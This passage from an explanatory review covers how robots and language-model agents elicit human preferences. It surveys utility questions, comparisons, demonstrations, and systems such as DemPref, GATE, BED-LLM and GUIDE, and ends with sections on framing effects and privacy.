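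| Ranking | More than one bit | Watch three or more and order them | Close calls lead to guesses |
| Demonstration | Something about every feature at once | Steer or guide the robot | Poor control, divided attention |
| Physical correction | What is wrong with the plan at one moment | Push a moving arm | One push changes several features |
| Feature question | The reason behind a choice | Name or pick a feature | The true reason may not be on the list |

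### Questions that ask for a number

Decision analysts use the standard gamble to measure how much someone values an outcome. They give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then look for the gamble between those two that the person finds as good as an intermediate outcome. For the coffee owner, the best outcome is quick coffee and an intact laptop, the worst is a ruined laptop, and the intermediate outcome is slow coffee by route B.

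The robot offers her a choice between slow coffee for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. She refuses the gamble at p = 0.5 and p = 0.8, accepts it at 0.99, and can't decide at 0.9. Slow coffee must then have the same utility as that last gamble:

u(slow coffee) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

For her, the delay is 0.1 worse than the best outcome and a ruined laptop is 1 worse, so a ruined laptop is ten times as bad as the delay. The robot should take route A only when the chance of ruining the laptop is below 10%.

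However, people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight medium and large ones. If a stated 90% feels like 80% to the owner, slow coffee is really worth 0.8 to her, and a ruined laptop is only five times as bad as the delay. An analyst can avoid this by offering her a choice between two gambles with even odds, so that the same distortion applies to every outcome and cancels out. But it won't cancel if the distortion also depends on what she stands to win or lose, as it does in some psychological theories.

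The owner answers a trade-off question with an amount. Suppose she says she would accept 20 seconds of delay for ten more centimetres of clearance. If her reward is linear, a centimetre is worth two seconds to her. Nine such answers, given without error, would fix the weights of ten features up to their overall scale. But people who fill in a number often reveal different priorities from people who choose between options, as in Slovic's road safety example.

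Health economists use both. A time trade-off asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in poor health. Someone who answers two years values the poorer state at 0.2. To value children's health states in Slovenia, researchers asked 1,276 adults to compare 15 pairs of states each in an online survey, and 210 adults to complete ten time trade-offs each in face-to-face interviews. The comparisons showed how much pain matters relative to mobility, for example, and the trade-offs put the results on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. A household robot could likewise rely mostly on comparisons and occasionally ask how much its owner would pay.

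### Comparisons, rankings and reasons

A comparison has two possible answers, so it can convey at most one bit, and "A or B?" conveys only 0.30 bits. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for preference learning, nevertheless favours comparisons and rankings for robots. It notes that people have trouble demonstrating a task on a robot with many joints, that pushing a robot can be unsafe, and that rating behaviour on a scale takes more mental effort than comparing.

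Ranking a set of trajectories can give more information than picking the best one. Picking the best of three has three possible answers and gives at most 1.58 bits. Ranking all three has six possible answers and gives at most 2.58 bits, which is more than the 2.32 bits possible from picking the best of five. This is consistent with a simulation result in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), where a robot learned as well from rankings of three trajectories as from the best of five. The paper modelled a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the better of the remaining two. A real person ranking three would have two fewer trajectories to watch than if she picked the best of five, though she might find the extra judgment tiring.

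The robot can also ask for the reason behind a choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to comparisons. Asking which of four features mattered most could convey up to two bits. It could also have helped the robot that heard "B" ten times and never learned about the person on the floor. If that robot had asked "Was that because of the laptop or the speed?" and accepted answers outside its list, a single "neither" would have revealed that the list was incomplete. But people don't always give their real reason. Slovic's work suggests that they may name whichever attribute makes their choice easiest to defend.

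### DemPref: a demonstration, then comparisons

Comparisons are least efficient at the beginning, when the robot must search a large space of possible weights and each answer gives it less than one bit of information. A demonstration gives information about all the weights at once, but imprecisely. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, therefore uses demonstrations to find roughly the right region and comparisons to narrow it down. Comparisons can also correct demonstrations that don't reflect what the person wants from a robot. For example, Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 study suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do.

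In simulation, a robot learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparison questions as from 30 questions alone with a car, 35 with a lunar lander and 20 with a robot arm. Bıyık and colleagues proved that demonstrations should come first, and also tested how much the order matters. A robot that used the demonstration from the start did consistently better than one that added it after the questions, but the difference was small. Leaving out the demonstration reduced performance more, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions.

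Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in every question. Whenever the simulated person preferred one of the new trajectories, that trajectory replaced the demonstration. This approach helped most when the demonstration was poor, presumably because the robot's suggestions then had more room to improve on it.

Fifteen people tested the basic version of DemPref on a real Fetch robot. They had to teach the robot to bring its gripper as close as possible to a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained the robot once with each of two systems, in an order that varied between participants. One system learned from five demonstrations, which people gave by steering the arm from a keyboard. The other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose these numbers so that a simulated person would teach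 both systems about equally well. The robot then performed the task three times with each learned reward, in a different layout from the one used in training.

Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them would choose DemPref for a similar task in future (p = 0.02 for both). Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations didn't reach for the target because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the arm in one of the test layouts.

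People didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, even though many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds while the robot prepared each question. DemPref also chose its questions by volume removal, which tends to make them harder to answer. The study is good evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations, but no participant trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the evidence that the demonstration helped comes from the simulations.

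### Finding what a demonstration left out

DemPref treats a demonstration as equally good evidence about every feature. But someone guiding a full cup across a table may concentrate on keeping it upright and forget about the laptop. Her paths then pass the laptop at all sorts of distances, just as they would if she didn't care about it, so the robot can't tell from them whether she does.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses that variation to decide what to ask about. If the tilt of the cup hardly changes over ten demonstrations but the distance to the laptop changes a lot, the person was probably controlling the tilt and probably not the distance. What counts as a lot differs by feature, so the robot simulates teachers who do and don't attend to each one and records how much their demonstrations vary. It then works out which set of neglected features best explains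 the variation in the person's demonstrations. The number of possible sets grows from 16 with four features to 256 with eight, so a language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features it classifies as irrelevant to the task.

The robot then names the neglected feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. It learns from the new demonstrations with a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others, and from the original demonstrations with a low β for the named feature and a high β for the others.

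Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. Before giving three new demonstrations for each task, they heard an explanation of this kind, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or received no guidance. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it selected, on a scale based on the range of available rewards. Scores rose by 0.021 when people heard an explanation, but fell by 0.016 when they watched the robot and by 0.018 when they received no guidance.

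The improvement depended on the separate values of β. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also lowered the score, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same values to all three kinds of demonstration, the three kinds no longer differed significantly. So the explanation helped largely because the robot then knew which feature the person had probably been thinking about. It also changed what people attended to. Nearly everyone who heard an explanation reported emphasising the named feature, while people who watched the robot often misjudged what it had got wrong.

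Explanations didn't reduce reported workload, and people were as likely to prefer watching the robot as hearing an explanation, with five votes each. One participant who liked watching said it was easier to make a small change to an existing path.

### Targeted questions with explanations

This method asks for another demonstration from someone who has just had trouble giving one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a later paper, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask comparisons about the neglected features instead. It proceeds as follows:

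1. Learn a distribution over the weights from the demonstrations and approximate it with a Gaussian.
2. Sort the features into three groups: well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. The variation test finds the underspecified ones, and GPT-5.2 votes ten times on whether each feature is relevant.
3. Edit the Gaussian to make a new prior. Keep what the demonstrations taught about the well-taught features. Make the prior flat for the underspecified ones, so that the demonstrations no longer count for them. Pull the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero, more strongly when more of the votes agree.
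4. Choose comparisons by information gain. Because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, the robot tends to pick trajectories that differ in those features.
5. Name the underspecified features and ask the person to focus on them when comparing the trajectories.

Step 3 matters because a standard active learner starts from whatever the demonstrations suggested. If the owner's careless paths passed close to the laptop, its initial estimate is that she likes the cup there, and it has to use its first questions to correct that estimate.

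Step 5 changes the response model. Each feature l now has its own β, which represents how much attention the person pays to that feature:

P(B chosen) = exp(Σ β_l w_l φ_l(B)) / (exp(Σ β_l w_l φ_l(A)) + exp(Σ β_l w_l φ_l(B)))

Σ means a sum over the features. Every β_l has the same value unless the person gets an explanation, in which case β_l keeps that value for the underspecified features and is zero for the rest, as if the person couldn't see those other features.

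Suppose the coffee robot knows that its owner gives speed a weight of 3 but doesn't know whether she gives clearance a weight of 0 or 2. It considers both equally likely and asks about routes A and B.

| Weight on clearance | P(B) if she considers everything | P(B) if she considers only clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

If she considers everything, she will probably pick A in either case because it is faster, and her answer yields 0.07 bits. If she considers only clearance, her answer yields 0.13 bits. The robot could get the same benefit without an explanation by showing her two equally fast routes, but not every room has two such routes.

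The robot can't learn from the focused question how much clearance matters relative to speed. An owner with weights of 2 for clearance and 1 for speed would answer it the same way as an owner with weights of 2 and 3, although the first wants route B and the second wants route A. The question also works only if people consider clearance alone, as the robot asks. If the second owner can't ignore speed, she will probably pick A. The robot, assuming that she considered only clearance, will then lower the probability that clearance matters to her from 0.50 to 0.19.

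### How well the targeted questions worked

Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and a second task in which an arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person, and under a rack. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered comparisons. The researchers scored the robot on the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

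Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited prior scored 13.0% higher on average than standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The paper's headline figure of up to 30.8% comes from one combination, after four questions, in which the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that edited only the irrelevant features gained less over the standard method. Much of the gain therefore came from discarding what the demonstrations had wrongly suggested about the neglected features. But when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

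Focused questions also had a drawback. When the teacher had neglected one feature, the edited prior with explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse. The list of weights can't have a length of more than 1, so as the robot became surer of the neglected feature and raised its weight, the others had to shrink. If the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, for example, the rest can have a combined length of at most 0.44. The robot couldn't learn from the focused answers that this had gone too far. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when or how to do it.

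Twelve participants then each tried the ordinary and the edited prior, both with and without explanations. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about a task whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten about a task whose demonstrations had neglected the person, for a total of 80 questions per participant. The robot chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers.

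The edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned rewards. Each alone helped about the same amount, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. The table shows workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which averages people's own ratings of six kinds of demand, including mental and physical effort, from 0 to 100.

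| Condition | Workload | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Edited prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary prior with explanations | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Edited prior with explanations | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The explanations significantly reduced workload, but people did not significantly prefer them. Explanations ranked better on average, and with only 12 participants the study could easily have missed a real preference. The comments suggest that opinions differed. Some participants were glad to know what to look at, while one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature and another liked being the one to balance the features. These last two objected to the same gap that hurt the simulated robot.

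The effects on learning were large for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher that ignored exactly one feature, not from the participants. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features, instead of having it work this out, and told participants the four things they should care about. Participants saw all the trajectories in simulation, because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe, and showing only safe ones would hide the bad behaviour that people need to reject. Merker and colleagues did try some learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen, where it had to avoid a stove and a cat. The edited prior kept the knife clear of both, while the standard method took it closer to whichever one the demonstrations had neglected.

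In a home, the sorting could go wrong in ways that the study didn't test. If the laptop always sat in a far corner during the demonstrations, its distance from the cup might vary so little that the robot would classify that feature as well taught. If an owner had an unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from a particular bowl, GPT-5.2 might classify the bowl as irrelevant. Ordinary comparisons could still correct that, but focused ones couldn't, because the response model ignores every feature that the robot didn't name.

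There is also limited evidence that comparisons are less work than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from their two studies, each with a different group of 12 people who received explanations. Physical demand was clearly lower for comparisons, averaging 3.8 against 31.7 for guiding the arm by hand. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not significant, and it narrowed to 20.1 against 22.7 when physical demand was excluded. People answered ten comparisons per task in one study and gave three demonstrations per task in the other, so these ratings don't show which format teaches a robot more for the same effort.

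## Asking in everyday language

An open question such as "Why that route?" lets the coffee robot's owner name a feature the robot has never considered, like the person on the floor. A comparison can't do this, because the robot builds comparisons from the features it already has.

The drawback is that the robot has no simple formula for the likelihood of the answer. For a choice between A and B, the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each answer under H1 and H2. An owner who replies in her own words could say "mind the laptop", "my thesis is on that table" or thousands of other things. A language model can estimate how probable each sentence is under each hypothesis. Suppose it puts "mind the laptop" at one in a million under H1 and one in twenty million under H2. Only the ratio matters, so the probability of H1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.95. But the estimate depends on her choice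 of words as well as her meaning. Another phrase for the same worry might have a ratio of five to one, which would raise the probability only to 0.83.

Choosing which open question to ask is even harder. Information gain averages over every answer the person might give, and nobody can list all the replies to "Why that route?" If the owner says "there's somebody sitting there", the robot also has to add a feature for that and decide how likely it was to matter before it can use Bayes' rule.

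### GATE: five minutes of questions

The simplest approach is to let a language model run the conversation, without explicit probabilities. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their experiments, GPT-4 read the conversation so far, asked the next question, and later predicted the person's choices from the transcript. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are only weak evidence of how well current models ask questions.

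In one version, the model asked open questions, such as what hobbies a person enjoys and why. In others, it asked yes-or-no questions or made up examples for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. The researchers also tried letting people chat freely with the model, but it repeated itself or followed the latest remark and strayed from the task.

The paper illustrates the benefit with a reader who writes a description of her tastes. She mentions science and finance but forgets tennis, which comes up only when the model asks about her hobbies.

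The study had 388 participants. Each spent up to five minutes on one task with one method, then answered a set of test questions:

- In the article task, they said which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles they would like to read.
- In the moral task, they judged whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in 28 situations, such as when the thief is hungry.
- In the email task, they judged whether 54 email addresses were well formed. This measured what people believed about the rules, not what they wanted.

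For comparison, some participants wrote a prompt describing their preferences instead of answering questions. In the article task, others labelled real news articles.

GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each test question. Li and colleagues scored each estimate by p(correct), the probability it gave to her actual answer. An estimate of 0.8 scores 0.8 if she says yes and 0.2 if she says no. They tracked how much this score improved with each minute of conversation, so a method did better if it learned early. They preferred p(correct) to plain accuracy because GPT-4 sometimes gave the same answer for a whole test set when it had to answer yes or no.

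Open questions led to better predictions than written prompts for articles and emails, and better predictions than labelled examples for articles. For moral judgments, they only matched written prompts. With 20 to 30 people per method in each task, the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference. In the email task, only the version that made up examples did significantly better than a model with no information about the person. People generally found answering the questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to label examples or say yes or no.

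The test sets were small so that everyone could finish them, and a single article made up 6% of a person's score. P(correct) also rewards overconfidence. If a reader likes 70% of the articles about tennis, a calibrated estimate of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while an estimate of 1 scores 0.70. The Brier score would favour 0.7. A higher p(correct) can therefore mean that the model learned more about someone or that its estimates moved closer to 0 or 1.

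### OPEN: dividing the work

GATE stores what it has learned as a transcript, so it has no distribution from which to calculate whether another question is worthwhile. OPEN, which Kunal Handa and colleagues published in 2024, splits the work between a language model and a Bayesian program. As *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the language model suggests features that might matter in the domain, and the program keeps a distribution over their weights and picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. The language model then puts that comparison into words, and the program updates the distribution after the person answers.

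This restores the likelihood, but the person can again only choose between two options. Her answers can't add a feature that the language model left out at the start. Tiwari and colleagues also object that the language model invents the features from a description of the domain, so the features may not predict real decisions.

### BED-LLM: hypotheses in words

A hypothesis can be written in words instead of as a list of weights. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses hypotheses such as a paragraph describing someone's taste in films, or just a name. The paper explains its method with the game of 20 Questions, in which the program has to guess a famous person. Suppose the answers so far have established that the person is male and was born in the twentieth century.

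1. *Propose hypotheses.* The language model lists varied people who fit the answers so far, such as Barack Obama, Hugh Laurie and Elvis Presley.
2. *Remove the ones that don't fit.* The model checks each name against every earlier answer. The program drops a name if any of those answers would have had a probability below 0.2, and gives the remaining names equal probabilities.
3. *Propose questions.* The model suggests about 15.
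4. *Score them.* For each name, the model estimates the probability of each possible answer. The program uses these estimates to calculate the information gain.
5. *Ask the best question,* record the answer and start again.

The paper gives these illustrative scores:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the program knew the person | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
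| Was he born in Antarctica? | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal scores badly because knowing that the person was Hugh Laurie would barely help predict the answer. Most earlier systems treated every answer as fully determined by the hypothesis, so they would have rated this question almost as highly as the one about Europe. Asking a film lover about her favourite ice cream has the same fault.

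Step 2 is necessary because language models don't reliably use what they have been told. After learning that the person was male, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. But the filter is crude, because it keeps or removes hypotheses without adjusting their probabilities to fit the answer. If the coffee owner says "B", that answer has a probability of 0.88 under H1 and 0.27 under H2. Both hypotheses pass, so the probability of H1 would stay at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.77. If she says "A", which has a probability of only 0.12 under H1, the program would rule H1 out completely. A single mistaken answer could therefore eliminate the true hypothesis, as it could under the strict reading of answers.

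BED-LLM doesn't ask open questions either. Choudhury and colleagues restrict it to multiple choice because they don't trust a language model's probabilities over long, complex outputs as a measure of uncertainty. In the film task, the last option is always "none of the above", so the person can at least reject the list.

The table shows the percentage of 100 targets that GPT-4o identified within 20 questions, with another copy of the model giving the answers.

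| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM scoring only how unpredictable the answer is | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

BED-LLM beat direct prompting by an average of 37.4 percentage points across six language models and the three sets of targets. But it was slower, taking about two and a half hours to play 100 animal games with one model, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting.

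Film preferences were harder because a description of someone's taste rarely settles how they would answer a question. The researchers took 200 real users' film ratings and had OpenAI's o3 turn each set into a written profile. A language model then played each user, answered five multiple-choice questions, and rated ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, but by a less striking margin than in 20 Questions. Choosing questions only by how unpredictable their answers were did no better than direct prompting. None of the real users answered a question or saw a recommendation.

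### GUIDE: free text as evidence

GUIDE accepts open answers and still keeps a distribution over weights. Tiwari and colleagues built it to recommend investment portfolios. Its features, which they call dimensions, combine measured properties of the portfolios, such as volatility and fees. The program stores 200 possible lists of weights, each with a probability. A client's message changes them as follows:

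1. The client writes that she is retiring soon and can't afford large losses.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, scores how strongly the message supports or opposes each dimension.
3. The program raises the probabilities of the weight lists that agree with those scores. A cap limits how much one message can change them.
4. If the message mentions something that no dimension covers, such as sustainability, the language model proposes a new one. The program accepts it only if it corresponds to measured properties, adds something new and doesn't combine properties that pull against each other.
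5. Once useful new dimensions stop turning up, the program compares several kinds of question. It can ask the client to choose between two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule such as "nothing above 40% risk". It normally picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how she would rank the portfolios, with some adjustments to stop one kind of question from dominating.

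Tiwari and colleagues call the update in step 3 a quasi-likelihood. A designer has to decide how much a clear statement should count, because the update doesn't estimate how probable the client's sentence was. If the coffee robot's designer decided that "mind the laptop" should triple the odds of H1, the probability of H1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. Tripling the odds may be reasonable, but Bayes' rule gives no reason to choose a factor of three over two or ten.

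Rules let GUIDE represent preferences that a weighted sum can't. If an owner won't accept any risk of a ruined laptop, a hard rule can exclude every route that carries that risk.

The tests used five invented investors, played by Claude Sonnet 5, and a catalogue of 75 portfolios. Each investor had hidden weights that determined which portfolio was best. The table gives the average regret over 50 simulations per investor. PEBOL, a 2024 system by Austin and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions and keeps a separate belief about each portfolio.

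| System | After 1 question | After 5 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| The same, with a prior from a survey of investors | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, with the search for new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE, with all kinds of question | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

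Tiwari and colleagues attribute GUIDE's early lead to both the survey prior and the search for new dimensions. In their results, however, the prior made no difference until they added the search, which suggests that finding the right features mattered most. Asking other kinds of question besides comparisons helped slightly at first, but after 15 questions the full system had three times the regret of the version that used only comparisons. The researchers think that later questions of these other kinds disturbed a distribution that already fitted well. In practice, GUIDE would stop asking questions once its ranking had settled.

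The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL is not entirely fair, because both ran on GPT-5.4-mini while GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, which is probably a stronger model. Language models that simply talked to the investors did much better than OPEN or PEBOL. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than these models for two of the five investors and was only competitive with them for the other three.

### What models ask when left to themselves

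Most people talk to a language model directly, without a Bayesian program in between. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models find out things that a user hasn't mentioned. In one task, GPT-4o played a user with a question and one to three hidden preferences. The model being tested could ask up to ten questions and had to give a new recommendation after each reply. It succeeded if GPT-4o, also acting as the judge, decided that one of these recommendations met every preference.

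Success rates across the whole benchmark ranged from 32% to 98% and depended heavily on the topic. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping.

One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then dietary restrictions, so it found out about the spicy food on its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about Indian regions, local dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

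The most common mistakes were to find a preference but then contradict or neglect it later in the conversation, or apply it only partly in the recommendation. A program that stores preferences outside the conversation, as GUIDE does, should be less likely to contradict or neglect them.

The models were small and newer ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are out of date. They also overstate how well the models would do with real travellers, who won't wait for the tenth list of restaurants. In a related task, where the models wrote summaries to suit a user, most success rates rose to nearly 100% when the simulated user could volunteer comments on the drafts. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider such users unrealistic, but the result suggests that showing people a draft may reveal more about what they want than asking another question.

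Models also differ in which information they rate as worth finding out. This causes the most difficulty in an open-ended interview, which may not lead to any particular decision. Without a decision to inform, the agent can't rank questions by value of information, so the model's own judgment determines where the conversation goes.

De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, gave 11 open-weight models short arguments about controversial topics and asked whether each argument was worth pursuing for a given purpose. A model's score was the probability it gave to "Yes". For most pairs of models, the correlation between their scores was between 0.2 and 0.6. For example, one argument claimed that a multi-party system would make it harder to pass policies. When the purpose was to discuss whether to oppose collectivism, the largest Llama model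 scored this argument 1.00 and all three Qwen models scored it 0.00.

These differences added up over simulated interviews of 100 steps. Every model chose from seven possible views at a time by the same rule, yet one covered 23 topics on average and another 45. Some models could also avoid repeating themselves, but only if told in the prompt that repeated information was less valuable. With that instruction, seeing the earlier answers lowered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score for near-repeats of confirmed views from 0.82 to 0.26. Without it, the score hardly changed. The smaller models showed little or no effect.

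A coin flip decided the answers in these interviews, so half of the views were confirmed regardless of their content. This isolates the models' choices but doesn't show which model would learn most from a person. The finding means that a designer who replaces one language model with another may change what the agent asks about, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

### Training a model to ask

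Because prompting alone gives variable results, some researchers train models to ask. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a complete written profile of someone's taste in films. A language model sorts the facts in the profile from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The program then deletes the facts one by one, starting with the most specific. In the paper's example, it first deletes a limited interest in animated musicals, then the favourite directors.

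Each step produces a training example that pairs what remains of the profile with the question that would recover the missing fact. A second model learns from these pairs which question to ask, given what it knows so far. Because the most general facts disappear last, it learns to ask about them first. Montazeralghaem and colleagues report that, with a language model playing the users, training improved the questions and made the reconstructed profiles more accurate. Like information gain, though, the goal of reconstructing a profile rewards learning facts that wouldn't change any recommendation.

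A good question can still annoy someone who doesn't want to answer it, so Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, also train agents to ask in the way a user likes. The agents' tasks are to search the web or find the part of a program that needs changing. The researchers make each detailed request vague, and a simulated user who knows the detailed version answers the agent's questions about it. The simulated users have 20 different preferences about the conversation, including how many questions the agent asks and when.

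The agent earns a reward for completing the task, with these adjustments for its questions:

- It gains 0.05 if the user can answer all of them from the detailed request.
- It loses 0.1 for each question that goes beyond the request and that the user can't answer.
- It loses 0.5 for each question that would make the user do extra work, such as reading code.
- It gains another 0.05 for following the user's preference about the conversation, and loses reward for violating it.

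The table shows scores out of 100 on the programming task. The trained agents all started from the same 36-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Finding the right code | Keeping the user's effort low | Following the user's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained only to complete the task | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained with all the rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

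Training only for results made the agent better at the task and worse at respecting how people wanted to talk to it. Adding the other rewards corrected the second problem with almost no loss in task performance. Sun and colleagues also report that real users were more satisfied with the trained agents on coding tasks.

The penalties suit a programmer who already knows what she wants, but they are less suitable for eliciting preferences that someone hasn't formed. The most useful question a robot could ask might be "Does it matter if I pass close to people?", but if the owner had never thought about it, this scheme would penalize the question as wasted effort.

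### Users played by language models

In this section, only the results from GATE and the follow-up study by Sun and colleagues involve real people answering questions. Simulated users cost little, can answer many questions without tiring, and have true preferences that researchers know. But they also tend to be built on the same assumptions as the system under test. For example, BED-LLM represents people as written profiles and was tested on simulated users defined by written profiles, while GUIDE assumes that preferences are a weighted sum and was tested on simulated investors whose preferences took that form.

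A simulated user can also answer as if reading its preferences from a list, and it says "I don't know" when its profile doesn't cover the question. A person asked about something she has never considered may instead make up an answer on the spot, as Slovic's work on constructed preferences suggests. Tests on simulated users therefore leave out much of what makes elicitation difficult.

Choudhury and colleagues partly address this by having one language model ask the questions and another answer them. BED-LLM kept its advantage in 20 Questions, and for films its lead was clearest in these mixed pairs. This shows that the method can tolerate some error in its response model. But two language models have probably learned from much of the same text, so their predictions of a film lover's answers may be closer to each other than to a real film lover's answers. CRED's delivery task is a reason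 for caution, since random questions that worked well with simulated users confused real ones.

Recorded interviews could improve the simulations here, just as recordings of people helped produce the most useful simulated builders for AssistanceZero. Researchers would still have to check the results on people who weren't in the recordings.

### Leading questions

A language model that writes questions can influence the answers. Suppose the coffee robot's program decides to ask about routes A and B. The language model could write "Shall I go straight there or take the long way round?" or "Is saving a few seconds worth risking your laptop?" The two questions offer the same routes, so the Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities for the answers and the robot makes the same update. But decades of research on framing suggest the owner may answer them differently. OPEN and GUIDE both leave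 the final wording to a language model, so both have this problem.

Li and colleagues looked for such an influence in GATE. For each test question, they compared the proportion of people who said yes after talking to GPT-4 with the proportion who said yes after only writing a prompt. The proportions were generally close, so there was no sign that the conversation had pushed everyone in one direction. But the proportions could also have stayed the same if the questions had made some participants stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient. Detecting that would require asking the same people before and after the conversation, and the study compared two different groups.

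Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. That is one of the main attractions of open conversation, but it also means the model influenced what they took into account. Li and colleagues warn that interaction might lead people to trust the model's predictions too much, though they say further work is needed to establish whether this risk is greater than with written prompts.

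A designer could reduce the problem by fixing the wording of important questions in advance, or by asking some of them twice in different words. If the owner's answer changes with the wording, the robot should treat it as weaker evidence about her laptop.

### Privacy

Open questions also collect more personal information than the task needs. To recommend articles, GPT-4 asked people about their hobbies and what captivated them about each one. Li and colleagues note that a little information about someone can sometimes predict a much wider range of personal characteristics. If the owner says "my thesis is on that table", the robot also learns that she is a student, whereas her choice between two routes reveals little beyond her view of the routes.

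The risk grows if the agent keeps the answers after the task ends. Tiwari and colleagues present GUIDE's record of a client as a portable profile that other applications could use. That would save people from answering the same questions again, but it would also share what they said about their retirement savings in settings where they might not have said it. An agent can limit what it collects by using value of information to rule out questions whose answers couldn't change the decision. But people may still volunteer more than they were asked for, so a designer also has to decide what the agent should forget.
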